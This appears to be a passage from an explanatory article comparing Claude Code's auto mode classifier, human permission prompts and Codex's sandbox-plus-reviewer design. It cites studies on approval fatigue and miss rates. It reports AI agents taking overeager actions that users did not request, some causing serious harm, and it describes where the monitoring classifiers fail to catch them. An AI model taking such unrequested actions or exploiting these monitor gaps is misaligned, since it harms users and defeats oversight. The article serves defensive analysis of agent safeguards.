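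The most direct evidence comes from a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

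The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier blocked on its own.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session may also partly reflect differences between testers, since people who reach 50 prompts quickly may be the ones who read least.

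The choice of commands also favoured the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the classifier's main known weakness is judging consent. Anthropic's article gives no false-block rate for either side in the study. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompts but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

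Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each for harm and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is less convincing because users chose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, quotes an engineer who switches to checking each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more dangerous work to begin with.

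### When asking amounts to allowing

Asking a habituated person about every uncertain action comes close to default-allow, even though the guardrail is nominally default-deny. If the person refuses only 13.6% of dangerous actions, the other 86.4% still run. At the 5% refusal rate seen after 50 prompts, 95% run.

Asking can then be worse than blocking without asking. In the last section, a call to `reconcile` had a benefit of 1, a possible loss of 1,000 and a 4% chance of being the dangerous kind that causes harm half the time. Blocking it was worth zero, and asking somebody who always answers correctly was worth 0.96. Suppose instead that the person approves every safe call and 86.4% of the dangerous kind. The average result is

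0.96 + 0.04 × 0.864 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000) = −16.3

Asking the person would be better than blocking only if they recognised the dangerous kind of action more than 95% of the time. A reviewer who has read the documentation might do that, but someone answering their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon almost certainly would not.

It makes more sense for the agent to ask rarely and to describe what the action will do. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its study if people see few such prompts and read each one carefully. People can also watch the work without approving every step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

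Claude Code already follows part of this approach for a few extreme commands, such as deleting the user's home directory. Under the default settings in November, auto mode in a terminal prompts the user with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers.

### Substitutes for a measure of uncertainty

Several parts of auto mode do some of the work that an uncertainty estimate would do.

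| Part | What it treats as doubtful | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tiers | Kinds of action the developers considered risky | A project edit that changes a running system |
| Trust list | Unlisted destinations | An unfamiliar command at a listed destination |
| Cautious first stage | Actions that might be dangerous | A dangerous action that looks harmless |
| Block counts | Sessions with repeated blocks | The first wrong approval |

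The classifier's published design has no separate estimate of how competent it is to judge an action. If the first stage finds nothing wrong with `reconcile`, the command runs as a familiar one would, even if the classifier has no basis for judging it. Claude Code refuses an action only when the classifier's verdict is to block it, or when the verdict is missing or unreadable.

Disagreement between the two stages might provide a rough warning. In Anthropic's figures, the first stage had flagged about 61% of the overeager actions that got through, and the second had released them. The stages also disagreed on about 8% of harmless actions. If the guardrail referred every disagreement to a person, and one action in 1,000 were dangerous, that person would see around 780 harmless prompts for each dangerous one. This would probably recreate the fatigue that auto mode was meant to avoid. The disagreement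 would be more useful for deciding when to look up documentation or try a dry run.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex decides whether an action needs approval mainly by what the action can access. By default, the agent can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands inside a sandbox without network access. A separate reviewing agent checks requests to go beyond those limits. Auto mode sends most shell commands to the classifier, while Codex runs them without review if the sandbox can contain them.

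Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Asking a person about every request would have meant 720 interruptions.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. Its miss rate of 9.7% is lower than auto mode's 17%, but we can't tell from these rates which system is safer, because Anthropic's figure comes from real actions, which may be harder to judge. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

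The two guardrails receive different evidence. Claude Code leaves tool results and the agent's prose out of its requests to the classifier, and Anthropic found that including them made the classifier worse on its overeager cases. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex's reviewer normally receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", Codex's reviewer may therefore be able to see where the identifier came from.

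Codex also handles repeated denials differently, interrupting the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Occasional false blocks therefore don't add up over many hours, as they would in a running total for the session. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

If a review times out, Codex sends the agent a message that the timeout alone doesn't show the action is unsafe.

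A call to `ledger-sync` that needed network access would go to the reviewer. The reviewer can run read-only checks to gather missing context, so it could look for documentation that explains what `reconcile` does. OpenAI reports that the reviewer rarely runs these checks, and doesn't describe any measure of competence that would trigger one.
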